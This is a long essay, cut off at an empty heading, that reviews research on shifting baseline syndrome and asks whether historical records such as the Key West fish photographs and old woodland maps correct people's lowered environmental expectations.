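# Whether Historical Records Correct Shifted Expectations

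## Shifted expectations and what correcting them would mean

Shifting baseline syndrome is the gradual change in what people consider normal when they lack experience, memory or knowledge of earlier conditions. A slow decline can then seem normal. The usual remedy is to show people records of the past, and old photographs are among the most striking. In *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, Loren McClenachan (2009) measured the fish in a collection of old photographs from Key West, Florida, and compared them with the fish in photographs she took on the same docks in 2007.

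The fish came from headboats, large charter boats that take up to 75 passengers to the reef for a day or half a day. After each trip the biggest fish went up on a display board, and whoever caught the largest usually won a small pool of money. Charles Anderson, a professional photographer, photographed these displays from 1956 to 1985. The boards had stayed the same size, so McClenachan could use them to work out the length of each fish, which she converted to weight with the standard formula for its species. She measured 865 fish from the archive and 410 from 2007, for a total of 1,275.

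Between the late 1950s and 2007, the average trophy fish shrank from 91.7 to 42.4 centimetres and from 19.9 to 2.3 kilograms, an 88% loss of weight. This was mostly because people were catching different species. Large groupers made up 66% of the landed weight in the late 1950s; by 2007, 72% of the fish on the boards were small snappers. Sharks were the only group that clearly shrank, from an average of about 195 centimetres to 91, but she had just 16 sharks at one end of the period and 12 at the other. Bans on catching two of the biggest grouper species account for some of the missing large fish, but the decline was still significant when she left out the protected species.

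McClenachan found no sign that anglers paid less for such trips or stayed at home. A day's fishing cost between $40 and $48 in 2007 dollars throughout the half-century, with no significant trend, and neither the number of trips nor the number of passengers per trip changed significantly between 1982 and 2006. She attributes this to a shifted baseline among the anglers. That may well be right, but she inferred it from prices and passenger counts. She measured fish, but did not ask anglers what they thought a normal catch was or test how looking at the photographs affects people.

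The idea that she applied to the anglers began as a criticism of scientists. Daniel Pauly, a fisheries biologist, named the syndrome in 1995 in a short article about his own profession. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the stocks at the start of its career as the baseline and measures later changes from there. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have fallen again, and the lower level becomes the new baseline. This can happen even if every scientist accurately records the losses during their own career, because the earlier losses are left out. The targets for rebuilding a stock then fall too. In a later essay for The Solutions Journal, Pauly points to laws that require managers to rebuild fish populations to their level of some 20 years before, when the populations were already depleted compared with 50 years before.

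Jeremy Jackson, the oceanographer who supervised McClenachan's work, made the same complaint about the Florida Keys. He told Aguilera (2009) that managers there had mistaken the reef they saw in the 1980s for a pristine one, though most of the prized species had dwindled to a small fraction of their natural numbers long before. The photographs do not show a pristine reef either. McClenachan notes that commercial boats had fished sharks heavily in the 1930s and 1940s and large groupers since at least the 1880s. Anyone who treats the earliest records in an archive as the natural state repeats the managers' mistake with a baseline a few decades older.

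### Four ways to be wrong about a change

*Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four kinds of misperception, extending an earlier typology by Papworth and colleagues. The study covers Qunli New Town, a district of Harbin in north-eastern China that replaced farmland, fishponds and marsh in the 2000s. Restoration of the wetlands and the river followed. The researchers interviewed 42 people there and compared the answers of 1,018 survey respondents with official records.

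Generational amnesia occurs when each generation takes the conditions of its own youth as normal because earlier experience does not reach it. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* (2014) reports an example from Arraial do Cabo in Brazil, where 73% of the older beach-seine fishers recognised one species of shark as overexploited, while beginners, who did not know it had once been more common, believed it was naturally rare in the region.

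In personal amnesia, a person who lived through a change comes to believe that present conditions always held. A pure case would be a fisher who once landed 100 fish a day, now lands 20, and insists that catches were never higher. Real cases are less clear-cut. The number of fish species in Harbin's river fell from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then rose to 64 by 2020. Gao and colleagues count residents as having personal amnesia if they knew the area before the recovery began but reported only improvement. These residents knew that conditions had changed but had forgotten the better years before the decline.

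Change blindness means failing to notice a change within one's own experience. One interviewee, a 28-year-old bank clerk, had come to Qunli every day during high school, while the town was being built. She noticed the high-rise buildings through the classroom window but missed the changes to the natural surroundings.

The last kind, memory illusion, is remembering a change that did not happen or misremembering the size or timing of one that did. As an example, Gao and colleagues cite the 48% of respondents who picked the wrong year for the start of the Qunli Bund wetland's restoration. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a multiple-choice question cannot distinguish a false memory from a bad guess, and many respondents were newcomers.

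Gao and colleagues call all four shifting baseline syndrome, whereas Papworth and colleagues had applied the name only to the two amnesias. The narrower usage seems preferable, because a resident who misdates a wetland by three years is wrong about its history but may not have changed their sense of what is normal.

The differences also affect the remedy. A beginner at Arraial do Cabo has no memory of his own to set against an archive, so he can simply accept it. An older resident who is certain that nothing has changed must choose between the archive and her own memory, and people tend to favor their own memories. Memory illusion is one reason to want documents, since old fishers can remember a steeper decline than the one that took place. In their review, *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, Soga and Gaston (2024) concede that most of the studies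 they collected lacked the historical data to rule out memory illusion. They doubt that it explains much, because nearly all the studies come from places where the environment really was getting worse.

### Four things a correction can change

It is not obvious what it would mean for a good record of the past to correct someone's shifted baseline, partly because the standard definitions don't separate what people expect from what they find acceptable. Soga and Gaston (2018), in *Shifting baseline syndrome*, define the syndrome as a gradual change in the "accepted norms" for the condition of nature. They also write of falling "accepted thresholds", and of each new generation accepting the situation in which it grew up as normal. But a norm can be either what usually happens or what ought to happen. A commuter whose train is late every morning can come to expect the delay without lowering her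 standard, and so still find it unacceptable.

The same ambiguity appears in the studies. In their later review, Soga and Gaston pool research that asks people which conditions they consider normal or healthy with research that asks how much conditions have changed, though they acknowledge that the second approach is more indirect. A respondent could describe past change accurately and still base their idea of healthy conditions entirely on the present. Soga and Gaston do exclude studies that looked only at support for environmental action, to avoid confusing people's baselines with their attitudes.

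Studying a historical record may affect a person in four separate ways. They may form a more accurate belief about the past. They may change their sense of normal, meaning the conditions they expect when nothing is wrong. They may change their standard, the level below which they judge conditions unacceptable. And they may act differently, for instance by voting for a restriction or fishing less.

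In a hypothetical family, a woman starts fishing a bay when a day's catch is 100 fish and retires when it is 50. Her daughter starts at 50 and retires at 20, and the granddaughter starts at 20. The first woman saw a loss of 50% and the second a loss of 60%. The granddaughter has seen no loss, although the catch has fallen by 80% since her grandmother began. No one in the family fished through the whole decline, so they can get the full figure only by joining their careers together, which is the use Pauly sees in combining the accounts of successive generations.

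The granddaughter visits an archive and finds logbooks from her grandmother's day. Before the visit, she thought the old catches were a little better than hers, perhaps 25. She considered 20 an ordinary day's catch and would have called the fishery a failure only if catches fell below 10. The table lists the possible outcomes of her visit.

| What changes | Past catch she believes in | Ordinary day for this bay | Lowest acceptable catch | What she does |
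|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 20 | 10 | Fishes as before |
| Belief | 100 | 20 | 10 | Fishes as before |
| Belief and sense of normal | 100 | 70 | 10 | Fishes as before |
| Belief, sense of normal and standard | 100 | 70 | 40 | Fishes as before |
| All four | 100 | 70 | 40 | Votes for a closed season |

The column for an ordinary day shows what she would expect to catch if the bay were in its usual condition, not what she expects to catch tomorrow. She will catch about 20 fish tomorrow whatever she has read, and it would be foolish to expect 70. Once the figure in this column rises, she sees a catch of 20 as a sign that something is wrong. She may still put up with it, as in the third row, where her lowest acceptable catch is still 10. Her present catch becomes unacceptable to her only when that limit rises to 40. In the fourth row she finds the state of the bay unacceptable but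 goes on fishing as before, perhaps because she has a boat to pay off or doubts that one vote will matter.

The four steps lead naturally from record to action, but people can skip some of them. A quota would cut her catch whether or not she had ever heard of the logbooks. She might also be angry about the 20 fish while regarding them as perfectly normal these days, like the commuter. Institutions, too, can have the record and base their standard on something else. In 2012 the UK's Joint Nature Conservation Committee used data from the previous ten years to draw up restoration objectives for the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* (2025) points out that historical records document vast ecological changes there since the early nineteenth century.

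People who form a more accurate belief about the past should not always adjust their standards fully to match it. In his essay for The Solutions Journal, Pauly observes that baselines can shift for the better. In the 1960s people smoked in enclosed public places everywhere, and young people now can hardly imagine how anyone put up with it. The same is largely true of the time when women could not vote. A photograph of a smoke-filled restaurant gives viewers a more accurate picture of the past, but nobody thinks it should lower their standard for indoor air. A record can show whether an old condition existed, but not whether it deserves to be a standard. This distinction is easy to overlook with fish because almost everyone would prefer more of them.

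Each of the four changes may last or fade independently of the others. A year after her visit, the granddaughter may remember the figure of 100 exactly while her lowest acceptable catch has slipped from 40 back to 12. Or she may vote once for a closed season and never go to another meeting. Soga and Gaston warn that the effect of giving people environmental information is often "limited and short lived", but the study they cite concerns the environmental education of children, so it is only loosely relevant to archives. They regard restoring nature as the most direct cure, since people can then see better conditions for themselves, and turn to information about the past where restoration would be too slow or is not feasible.

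To find out how far the logbooks had corrected the granddaughter's expectations, a researcher would need to ask her what the catch was in her grandmother's time, what an ordinary day in the bay should bring, and at what catch she would want the fishery closed. The researcher would also need to observe what she did, then repeat the questions and observations a year later. The first question alone would test only her knowledge of history.

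McClenachan infers what anglers take as normal from what they pay for a day's fishing in Key West, but expectations can change without changing what people pay. An angler might know all about the groupers of 1957, think the modern catch a disgrace, and still pay $45 because he likes a day on the water. Boat owners may also set fares by the price of fuel and what nearby boats charge. The passenger counts are less help than they seem, because they start in 1982. By the early 1980s the average trophy fish in the photographs was already down to about 60 centimetres (based on a small sample of 41 fish), so the counts would miss any loss of customers during the steepest part of the decline.

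The same question arises for human decision-making. AI systems are taking over decisions that people used to make, and those who start work after the change may think it normal for people to decide little. Some researchers call the gradual transfer of influence from people to machines "gradual disempowerment". If it happens, a record of what people once decided for themselves might change later generations' standards and actions, or it might only inform them about the past.

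## Whether expectations shift because information is missing

Showing people archives makes sense as a remedy only if they accept a depleted bay as normal because they do not know what it used to hold. If so, people who saw the earlier conditions should have higher baselines than people who came later, and should hardly need an archive. Latecomers should raise their baselines to match once they learn about the past.

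A difference between what old and young people describe is not enough to show that baselines have shifted. In *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009), Papworth and colleagues require that the environment has changed and that researchers compare people's perceptions with data on the change. If old fishers describe bigger catches than young ones do, the old fishers may be misremembering, and researchers can't know which group is mistaken without landing records or similar data.

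### The gap between old and young

For their 2024 review, Soga and Gaston collected 73 studies from 30 countries, with 77 measures of what people perceived. Older or more experienced people had the higher baselines in 55 measures, or 86% of the 64 that gave a clear result. Younger people had the higher baselines in 9, and the other 13 measures were unclear or conflicting. If age made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The pattern was strongest for the depletion of natural resources, mostly fish, where it appeared in 22 of 23 measures. For climate change, it appeared in 24 of 31, with another 11 unclear.

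Soga and Gaston reached these figures by vote counting. The studies differed too much in their questions, and often included too few statistical details, for the reviewers to average the results. Instead, they gave each measure one vote for the direction of its result, regardless of statistical significance or sample size, so a survey of a dozen people counted as much as one of 2,000. Where a measure covered several outcomes, such as the abundance of several species, more than 70% of them had to point the same way.

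The tally doesn't show how large the age gap is. If older fishers in every study remembered 21 fish a day and younger ones 20, every study would count as finding a gap, even though the difference would be trivial. The few studies that measured the gap found very different sizes. In Alaska, the share of people who thought that water had become dirtier and scarcer was over 70% lower in the younger generations than in the older ones. In an Italian study, the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest. Other studies found almost no difference. Soga and Gaston also suspect that fisheries researchers who looked for an age gap and didn't find one may not have published, which would inflate the tally of 22 out of 23.

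Every study in the review was also cross-sectional, meaning that researchers questioned people of different ages at a single point in time. Such a survey cannot separate the effect of having lived longer from the effect of having grown up in a different world. Suppose that in 2020 the 70-year-olds around a bay call 80 fish a normal day's catch and the 30-year-olds say 40. The older group may have learned what was normal when fish were plentiful, which would be a cohort effect. In that case, the 30-year-olds will still say 40 when they are 70 in 2060, and the community's baseline will have fallen. Or people may remember the past more fondly as they get older, which would be an age effect. The 30-year-olds will then say 80 by 2060, and the community's baseline will not have moved. Both explanations fit the 2020 survey. To tell them apart, researchers would have to repeat the survey years later,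 and Soga and Gaston found no study that had done so.

Another difficulty is that many of the surveys asked how much conditions had changed. Munteanu, Sousa-Silva and colleagues point out in *Species changes are being misperceived* that older people in a declining environment have experienced more change. A 25-year-old fisher who reports little change since he started may be right, and may still know from his grandfather that catches were once five times as large.

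### People who lived through the change

Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, asked 330 people about conditions for ten British bird species at the time of the survey and when the participant was 18, and compared the answers with long-term population data. Older participants' answers agreed with the data significantly better than younger participants' answers did. Older participants were also more likely to think that three declining species needed conservation action. Jones and colleagues conclude that younger people know less about past conditions and that this could weaken support for conservation. The age gap in support might also have other causes, such as a difference in how much older and younger people care about birds.

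Munteanu and colleagues made a similar comparison in the Black Forest in Germany, with less encouraging results. In their preprint, 311 people judged how eight kinds of tree and ten species of bird had changed in abundance since they were 18. The researchers counted an answer only if the respondent could recognise and name the species. Half of the respondents had lived in the region for 28 years or more, and half spent at least 14 hours a week outdoors. They were well placed to notice changes, yet 66% of their 4,095 judgements were wrong.

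The most common error was change blindness, with respondents reporting no change in a species whose numbers had changed in 1,219 judgements. In another 1,110, they noticed a change but got its size or direction wrong. Munteanu and colleagues label these errors "shifted baselines", although misremembering the size of a change is closer to a memory illusion. Respondents judged trees correctly in 797 of 1,950 cases, or about 41%. The researchers sorted the tree trends into increase, stability and decline, so a random guess would have been right about a third of the time.

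Respondents' accuracy depended much more on the species than on their age. Species accounted for 56% to 59% of the explanatory power of the statistical models, compared with 5% to 7% for age. People between 30 and 50 did better and people over 60 missed more changes, but both effects were very small. Respondents were also more likely to miss an increase than a decline. They tended not to notice that blackbirds were increasing, although blackbird numbers had more than tripled since the 1960s, but they were fairly accurate about the capercaillie, a large grouse that had declined by 73%.

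Newspapers may explain this result for the capercaillie, which had some of the heaviest media coverage of the 18 species. The blackbird and the fieldfare, a thrush, had almost none, and the fieldfare was among the species whose change people were most likely to miss, despite a 93% decline. Munteanu and colleagues present the link with coverage as speculation, and respondents who said they relied on the media were not noticeably more accurate. But if they are right, people sometimes mistake what they read about a decline for their own memory of it. Records would then be useful even to people who were there at the time.

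The error rate may overstate how often respondents were wrong, because the bird figures cover the whole state of Baden-Württemberg and a respondent who contradicted them may have described her own patch of forest correctly. But the respondents were volunteers, probably more interested in nature than most people, so a random sample might well have done worse.

Age mattered for British birds but not in the Black Forest, and the difference may depend partly on which question the researchers asked. In her doctoral thesis, *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, Jones (2021) used data from the UK and Finland to compare questions about how common species were relative to one another with questions about whether each species had increased or declined. Some participants judged relative abundance better than others, including those who could recognise more species and those with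 more years of birdwatching. Accuracy on trends varied only by species. Munteanu and colleagues also asked about trends and found that the species mattered far more than the person. People can apparently know that a species used to be common and still be poor at judging whether a given species has increased or declined.

### Latecomers with access to the past

If ignorance lowers baselines, a community that passes on its knowledge should be able to keep them from falling. Coral scientists seem to have done this. In *Historical baselines of coral cover on tropical reefs*, Eddy, Cheung and Bruno (2018) surveyed 195 people, of whom 133 were professional scientists and most of the rest students. They had first seen a reef between 1960 and 2016. Respondents reported the highest coral cover (the share of the seafloor under living coral) they had ever seen, and estimated what the average would be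 in shallow water if humans had never affected reefs.

People who had started observing reefs more recently had seen lower maximum coral cover. Yet their estimates of the natural average, which had a mean of 59% across all respondents, were no lower than other people's and if anything were slightly higher. Eddy and colleagues suggest that information had spread and produced a consensus, so that a student who had dived only on damaged reefs gave much the same figure as someone who had dived in the 1970s.

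The survey's design encouraged that outcome. The researchers told respondents that the aim was to develop a consensus, and to combine their own observations with the literature and what they had heard from colleagues. They recruited through Twitter and a coral mailing list, where people hear much the same things. Respondents could also agree on a wrong figure. The early reef surveys that Eddy and colleagues plotted for comparison range from 50% in the Caribbean in 1977 to 28% on the Great Barrier Reef in 1985, and all of them came after considerable human damage. No one measured coral cover before people began to affect it, so the study cannot meet Papworth and colleagues' condition of comparing perceptions with data. The researchers also asked only about the past, so a young diver could answer 59% and still be delighted by a reef with 25%.

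Jones's thesis includes a related test with people who manage British nature reserves. For six bird species, she asked how many pairs their own reserve had, how many it could have at most, and how many it should aim for. The question about targets comes closer to measuring a standard than any question in the coral survey. More and less experienced participants did not differ significantly in their answers for any species. She calculated that even if a larger sample revealed a difference, it would be too small to matter much in practice. The bird counts involved in managers' work may protect them from shifted expectations, but the thesis does not test this directly, and people who choose to manage reserves differ from the public in many other ways.

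Knowledge can also pass between generations without documents. In *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026) asked 210 residents of two rural communities in north-eastern Brazil whether ten native medicinal plants had become more or less available since their childhood or their first contact with the plant. One community is beside a degraded forest, and the other is beside a forest that a sugar company guards against fire and logging. The answers did not differ significantly by age in either community, although some of the older groups could name more medicinal species than the young adults. The researchers suggest that elders had passed on what they knew, and many residents reported learning the uses of plants from others.

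This is weaker support than the coral survey. Da Silva and colleagues had no data on how abundant the plants had been, so they could not check the answers. Long-term residents beside the guarded forest said that it had barely changed in recent decades. If so, older and younger residents would have had no reason to disagree. The plants also grow in small orchards near people's homes, so residents could have kept seeing them even if the forest deteriorated.

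### Wrong information and lack of attention

Gao and colleagues' study of Qunli New Town in Harbin is the most useful for working out why people get the past wrong, because its survey covered where respondents got their information and what they did when they visited natural areas. The 1,018 respondents answered 14 questions about the area's past and present, from earlier land use to the plants in the new parks, and were scored on the number they got right.

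How long people had known the place predicted their scores, but their age did not. The regression implies that, other things being equal, someone who first came ten years later than another respondent would get about a fifth fewer of the questions about the past right. This is what we would expect if people don't know about conditions they never saw. It also suggests that studies using age as a stand-in for experience will sometimes mislead, because a 60-year-old who moved in last spring knows as little about the place's past as a student who arrived at the same time.

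The number of correct answers also rose by about 6% with each step up a five-point scale of interest in visiting nature, and by about the same amount with each step up in time spent per visit. Touching, smelling and seeing nature directly had only a marginal effect. People can evidently walk through a wetland every week and learn very little about it. More educated respondents also did better, so some of the score may reflect skill at taking quizzes.

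People who got their information from television gave about 8% fewer correct answers about the past. Gao and colleagues link inaccurate perceptions to media sources, but television was the only medium with a significant effect. Newspapers and websites dropped out of their models. The television is state-run, and one interviewee had learned from it that the local river had never been seriously polluted in this century, which is untrue. She had wrong information rather than none, so an accurate record would have to compete with a source she already trusted. The survey can't show that television caused the errors, since people with little interest in the river may just watch more television.

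Most respondents in Harbin described the direction of change correctly for green space, water quality and fish. But people misjudged recovery as well as decline. The answers included every possible pattern of change, even though those who arrived after 2009 could have seen only improvement. People who had lived in the old town or visited it often knew significantly less about the new one. A retired engineer of 88, who had once worked at the local pumping plant, saw no reason to go there any more. He lacked information about the present, which an archive would not supply.

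Gao and colleagues also asked why people were unsure of their answers. Respondents could give more than one reason:

| Reason | Share of respondents | What a historical record could do |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer with little experience of the area | 34% | Supply what they never saw |
| No source of information on local conditions | 25% | Supply the source |
| Paid little attention to nature during visits | 32% | Show them what they missed, if they look at it |
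| Too busy to experience local nature carefully | 20% | Very little, unless it reaches them without effort |
| Once knew but could not remember | 16% | Remind them |

The percentages come from the survey, while the last column is inferred from the reasons. The survey answers should not be taken too literally, because people who failed to notice a change may not know why they missed it. Still, respondents cited lack of attention about as often as being new to the area, and the two problems need different remedies.

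### Expectations that move while the records are there

Weather is a good test of whether missing information causes expectations to shift, since temperature records are public and forecasters quote them constantly. Even so, people's idea of normal weather seems to follow the last few years. Moore and colleagues (2019) studied how remarkable people on Twitter found unusual temperatures. *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users* reports that they found extreme temperatures were becoming less notable and that the accepted idea of normal weather adjusted over about five years.

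*Decoding climate anomalies* uses the European heatwave of August 2003 to show how much the choice of reference period matters. That month looks extreme against a 30-year reference period. But if it were compared with the average for only five years, 2018 to 2022, which were hot and dry, most decision-makers would probably not see it as extreme. Someone whose expectations came only from those five summers would make the same mistake about a similar August in the future.

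Missing information is not a convincing explanation for the shift. Most adults lived through the cooler summers of 10 or 15 years earlier, and they may still remember them but no longer use them for comparison. However, people post on Twitter about what they find worth mentioning, and they may stop mentioning the heat because everyone has heard it before. If a survey asked them directly what temperature is normal for July, they might draw on memories from further back.

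Moore and colleagues also found that the posts did not become less negative as extreme temperatures became less notable. People had apparently stopped being surprised by the heat without minding it any less. If that holds more generally, a record that restored the old sense of normal might help less than its advocates hope.

### Which misperceptions a record could correct

The case for records is strongest for people who never saw the past and have no other way to learn about it. One of the Harbin interviewees, a 30-year-old junior researcher, had looked for a database on earlier conditions in Qunli and found none. Few news reports had covered those conditions, and most of the pages had since disappeared. An archive would have given him what he was looking for. The coral survey suggests that such knowledge can spread through a whole profession, so its newest members start with roughly the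 same picture of the past as its oldest members.

Inattention is harder to correct. A chart of fieldfare numbers would show a Black Forest resident that she had missed a 93% decline, but it would not make her notice a later decline in some other bird that nobody writes about. She would need someone to keep counting birds and publishing the results, because an archive that stops in 1985 cannot show changes that began in 1990.

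If expectations shift through adaptation, people may know the record well and still judge by recent experience. In laboratory experiments, too, people's categories can drift with the examples they have just seen. Seeing the temperatures of the 1970s once is unlikely to outweigh five more hot summers. Soga and Gaston warn that the effects of environmental information often fade, which would be especially relevant here. A record might work better if people saw it each time they judged the present, for instance if every forecast gave the 30-year average next to the day's temperature. But many forecasts already do something similar, and expectations seem to have shifted anyway.

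## What people want after seeing past conditions

The simplest way to test whether historical records correct shifted expectations is to show a record to some people, withhold it from others, and ask both groups what they want. *The impacts of knowledge of the past on preferences for future landscape* (Hanley, Ready and colleagues, 2008) reports such a test in two British national parks. The researchers examined whether people would choose a different future for a landscape after learning how it once looked or what earlier visitors had thought of it.

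### Old maps and a choice about trees

In July and August 2005, a market research firm interviewed 504 people in Loch Lomond and the Trossachs National Park in Scotland and 502 in the Lake District National Park in England. In each park, half were tourists and half were residents. The interviewers showed everyone a map of the present woodland and explained that the park authority had to choose a strategy for the next 20 years. It could fell some of the evergreen plantations or plant more trees, mainly broadleaved species such as oak and ash. Respondents ticked a box from 1 to 9, where 1 to 4 meant felling, 5 meant leaving the woods as they were, and 6 to 9 meant planting.

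Some of them also received historical information. In the Trossachs, a quarter saw a map of the woods in the 1750s, a quarter saw one from about 1890, a quarter saw both, and the rest saw neither. The interviewers described the old woods aloud as people looked at the maps. In the Lake District, the information came from travel writers. A quarter of respondents got a passage by Daniel Defoe, who found the hills barren and frightening in 1722. Another quarter got one by the naturalist Thomas Pennant, who found them noble and picturesque in 1772. A quarter got both passages, and the rest got neither.

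Hanley and colleagues call this a split-sample design. In such a design, what each person sees is normally chosen at random, but their discussion paper doesn't explain how the interviewers assigned people to groups.

The researchers then fitted a multinomial logit model, which estimates how likely a person is to choose each of several options. It took account of the history people had seen, whether they lived in the park, and how special, wild and long-inhabited they thought it was. The model gave these probabilities, in per cent:

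| History | Residents: fell | Residents: keep | Residents: plant | Visitors: fell | Visitors: keep | Visitors: plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trossachs** | | | | | | |
| No old map | 35.3 | 21.0 | 43.7 | 12.8 | 21.3 | 66.0 |
| 1750s map | 24.4 | 17.6 | 58.0 | 7.7 | 15.6 | 76.7 |
| 1890 map | 37.5 | 10.4 | 52.1 | 13.2 | 10.2 | 76.6 |
| Both maps | 22.2 | 20.0 | 57.8 | 7.0 | 17.5 | 75.6 |
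| **Lake District** | | | | | | |
| No reading | 15.3 | 43.2 | 41.4 | 13.5 | 40.3 | 46.2 |
| Pennant (favourable) | 13.5 | 39.0 | 47.5 | 11.7 | 35.9 | 52.3 |
| Defoe (unfavourable) | 11.3 | 34.8 | 53.8 | 9.8 | 31.7 | 58.6 |
| Both readings | 10.3 | 35.6 | 54.1 | 8.8 | 32.4 | 58.8 |

In the Trossachs, the maps changed people's choices overall, and the effect was significant at the 5% level. The 1890 map on its own had the largest effect on the wish to keep the woods as they were, cutting it from about 21% to 10%. Residents and visitors show the same pattern partly because the model assumes that the maps affected both groups alike, although Hanley and colleagues tested this assumption and found no sign of a difference. In the Lake District, every reading moved the figures in the same direction as the maps had, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Defoe's passage came closest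 to significance.

The paper concludes that learning about the past makes people less attached to the status quo. This fairly summarizes the direction of the Trossachs results, but it depends heavily on one group. Residents who saw both maps were about as likely to want the woods kept as those who saw neither. Each group had only about 126 people, and 97 of the 504 respondents in the park preferred the status quo. The drop from 21% to 10% therefore represents about a dozen people.

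Hanley and colleagues also asked those who wanted felling or planting how much they would pay for it. Residents would pay through higher local taxes for ten years, and visitors through parking fees. Across the whole Trossachs sample, the average was £2.48 for planting and £1.23 for felling. Neither the maps nor the readings had a detectable effect on these amounts, but the groups were too small to rule out an effect.

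The average payment is also an awkward measure here, because a record can change who gets asked. Suppose ten people want planting and would each pay £3. After seeing a map, five more are mildly in favour and would each pay £1. The average falls from £3 to £2.33, even though support has grown and the total has risen from £30 to £35. For this reason, Hanley and colleagues trust the choices between options more than the payments.

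### A target or a looser hold on the present

An old map doesn't make clear how people should respond to it, as a reminder of a past flood or a political message about better days does. People who see one may want the old woods back, or they may conclude that the landscape has always been changing and that its present state isn't special. Hanley and colleagues favour the second explanation. If they are right, the correction would be much weaker, because a person who no longer minds change could accept a change for the worse.

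The figures for the 1890 map fit the looser attachment quite well. Far fewer people wanted to keep the woods as they were, but those who wanted a change split between felling and planting much as they did without a map. Among residents, the ratio of planting votes to felling votes was about 1.2 without a map and 1.4 with the 1890 map. The 1750s map only slightly reduced the wish to keep the woods as they were, but it raised the ratio to 2.4. People who had seen the older woods seem to have become surer about which way the park should go, which looks more like having a target.

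It is hard to conclude more from this because the paper doesn't report how much woodland each map showed. If the park had fewer trees in 1750 than in 2005, planting would have made it less like its past. Neither option amounted to a restoration, either. The descriptions focused on oak, ash and other broadleaved trees, while 70% of the park's woodland in 2005 was conifer plantation. Someone who wanted the old woods back could have voted to plant oaks or to cut down spruces. The description accompanying the 1890 map also quoted a Victorian account that praised plantations for beautifying the countryside, which may have made planting more appealing to some respondents.

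The looser-attachment theory also doesn't fit the results well, because people who saw both maps were nearly the least willing to let the landscape change again. They had the clearest evidence that it kept changing, so under the theory they should have been the most willing. Hanley and colleagues suggest that the 1750s map may have been harder to read, which could explain why it had less effect than the 1890 map. But that doesn't explain why adding it would cancel most of the 1890 map's effect. With groups this small, chance may be the best explanation.

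Defoe's passage had an uncertain effect, but it is still informative because nobody would adopt his barren hills as a target. If it did make people keener on planting, it must have done so by weakening their attachment to the present landscape or by making them want to get further away from the past one. Another problem with the Lake District results is that the questionnaire put woodland at about a third of the park's area, whereas the paper gives 12% elsewhere. If neither figure is a misprint, respondents overestimated how many trees the park had when they chose whether to add or remove them.

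The study did not measure the first two of the four changes a record might produce. The researchers didn't ask what people believed about the old woods before or after seeing the maps, or how much woodland they would consider normal. A preference also differs from a standard, because a visitor can want more oaks and still find the present spruces acceptable. Similarly, the granddaughter in the fishing family would have preferred 100 fish to 20 long before she opened a logbook.

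Long-time residents were no more likely than newcomers to want the parks changed, and frequent visitors were no more likely than occasional ones. This is weak evidence against the idea that people's preferences depend on what they have seen of the past, though even long-time residents have seen only a small part of a forest's history.

### Paying to protect a declining reef

A survey in Japan found a stronger link between how people see the past and what they would pay for conservation. For *Shifted Baselines Reduce Willingness to Pay for Conservation*, McClenachan, Matsuura and colleagues (2018) questioned 422 residents of Okinawa, where the government and fishing communities had recently set up several marine protected areas. Residents who thought the reefs had declined over the previous ten years were willing to pay $256.80 a year for a new protected area, compared with $102.50 for those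 who did not think so.

Willingness to pay is the most a person says they would pay for a change. The researchers inferred it from people's choices instead of asking for a figure. They gave each respondent a series of cards, each showing three possible futures for the reef. Two included a protected area, with stated effects on fishing, coral and coastal development and a monthly cost of between 100 and 1,000 yen. The third had no protected area and cost nothing, but conditions got worse. If people keep choosing a protected area as its price goes up, they must value it at more than that price.

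The statistical model turns the choices into weights. Across the whole sample, having any protected area had a weight of 7.618, and each yen of monthly cost had a weight of −0.00536. Dividing the first by the size of the second gives about 1,421 yen a month, or $142 a year at the exchange rate of the time. A 30% improvement in all three conditions added only $22, for a total of $164.

So people were paying mostly to have a protected area and hardly at all for what it would achieve. Likewise, about $145 of the $154 difference between the two groups comes from how much they valued having a protected area at all, and most of the rest comes from a greater interest in coral. If residents who had noticed a decline were insisting on a richer reef, we might expect them to pay much more for larger improvements.

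The dollar amounts are also less reliable than they look. The highest price on any card was 1,000 yen a month, or about $100 a year, so the figure of $256.80 is an extrapolation to more than twice the highest price anyone was offered. The difference in support between the groups is statistically solid, but its size in dollars depends on the model.

McClenachan and colleagues conclude that communicating environmental decline is essential to engaging the public. Their survey can't establish this, because it compared people who already differed in what they had noticed and did not show anyone a record. One person in Okinawa might snorkel every weekend while her neighbour never goes near the water. The snorkeller is more likely to see the coral dying and also more likely to pay to protect it, but both may follow from her love of the reef. Her neighbour could learn about the decline from a chart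 of coral cover and still not care about the reef as she does. The causation could also be reversed, since people who support protected areas may be readier to believe that the reef needs one.

McClenachan and colleagues counted respondents as perceiving decline if they said that none of four things (coral, fish numbers, fish diversity and fish size) had increased, and that at least one had decreased significantly or at least two had decreased. The paper describes everyone else as seeing no change. That group would include a resident who thought the fish had become slightly smaller and everything else had stayed the same. The researchers describe the people who reported decline as accurate, but they didn't compare the answers with measurements from local reefs.

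Ten years is also a short time for a baseline to shift. Someone who missed a decline between 2004 and 2014 would usually have change blindness or personal amnesia, and a 30-year-old who noticed it might still not know what her grandparents had seen.

One suggestion in the paper does give a reason to expect records to work. People tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size, which economists call loss aversion. Someone who thinks the reef has declined would see a protected area as a way to make good a loss, while someone who thinks the reef has always been like this would see it as a bonus. If seeing a record convinced people that they had lost something, they might place a higher value on getting it back.

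Researchers could easily test this by showing coral surveys to half of the residents who believe that nothing has changed, then giving the cards to all of them. Those who see the surveys might not respond as the snorkeller does, because learning that a reef used to be better is different from losing it after swimming over it for years.

### Frozen lakes and winter temperatures

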